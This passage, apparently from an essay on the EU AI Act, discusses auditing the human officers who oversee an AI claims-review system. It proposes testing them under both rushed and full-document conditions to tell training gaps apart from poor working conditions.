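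Critics can also object that auditing individuals shifts blame from a badly designed system to the people overseeing it. If officers miss half of the errors, the office may send them for training but keep the 30-second schedule. The law partly supports this objection. Article 14 requires oversight measures to come from the system's design or from steps the provider specifies for the deployer, and Article 26 makes the office responsible for supporting its overseers.

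The audit should therefore vary the working conditions as well as the claims. Officers could review some test claims on the normal schedule and others with 15 minutes and the original documents. If they catch 40 percent of errors in the first condition and 70 percent in the second, the office's working conditions account for 30 points of the shortfall. With a little over 40 seeded errors in each condition, the audit would detect a difference that large about four times out of five, so the original 97 errors would be enough if officers' results are roughly independent.

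Training might help with some of the remaining 30 percent. If nearly everyone misses the same kind of error even with the full file, the office should report it to the provider.
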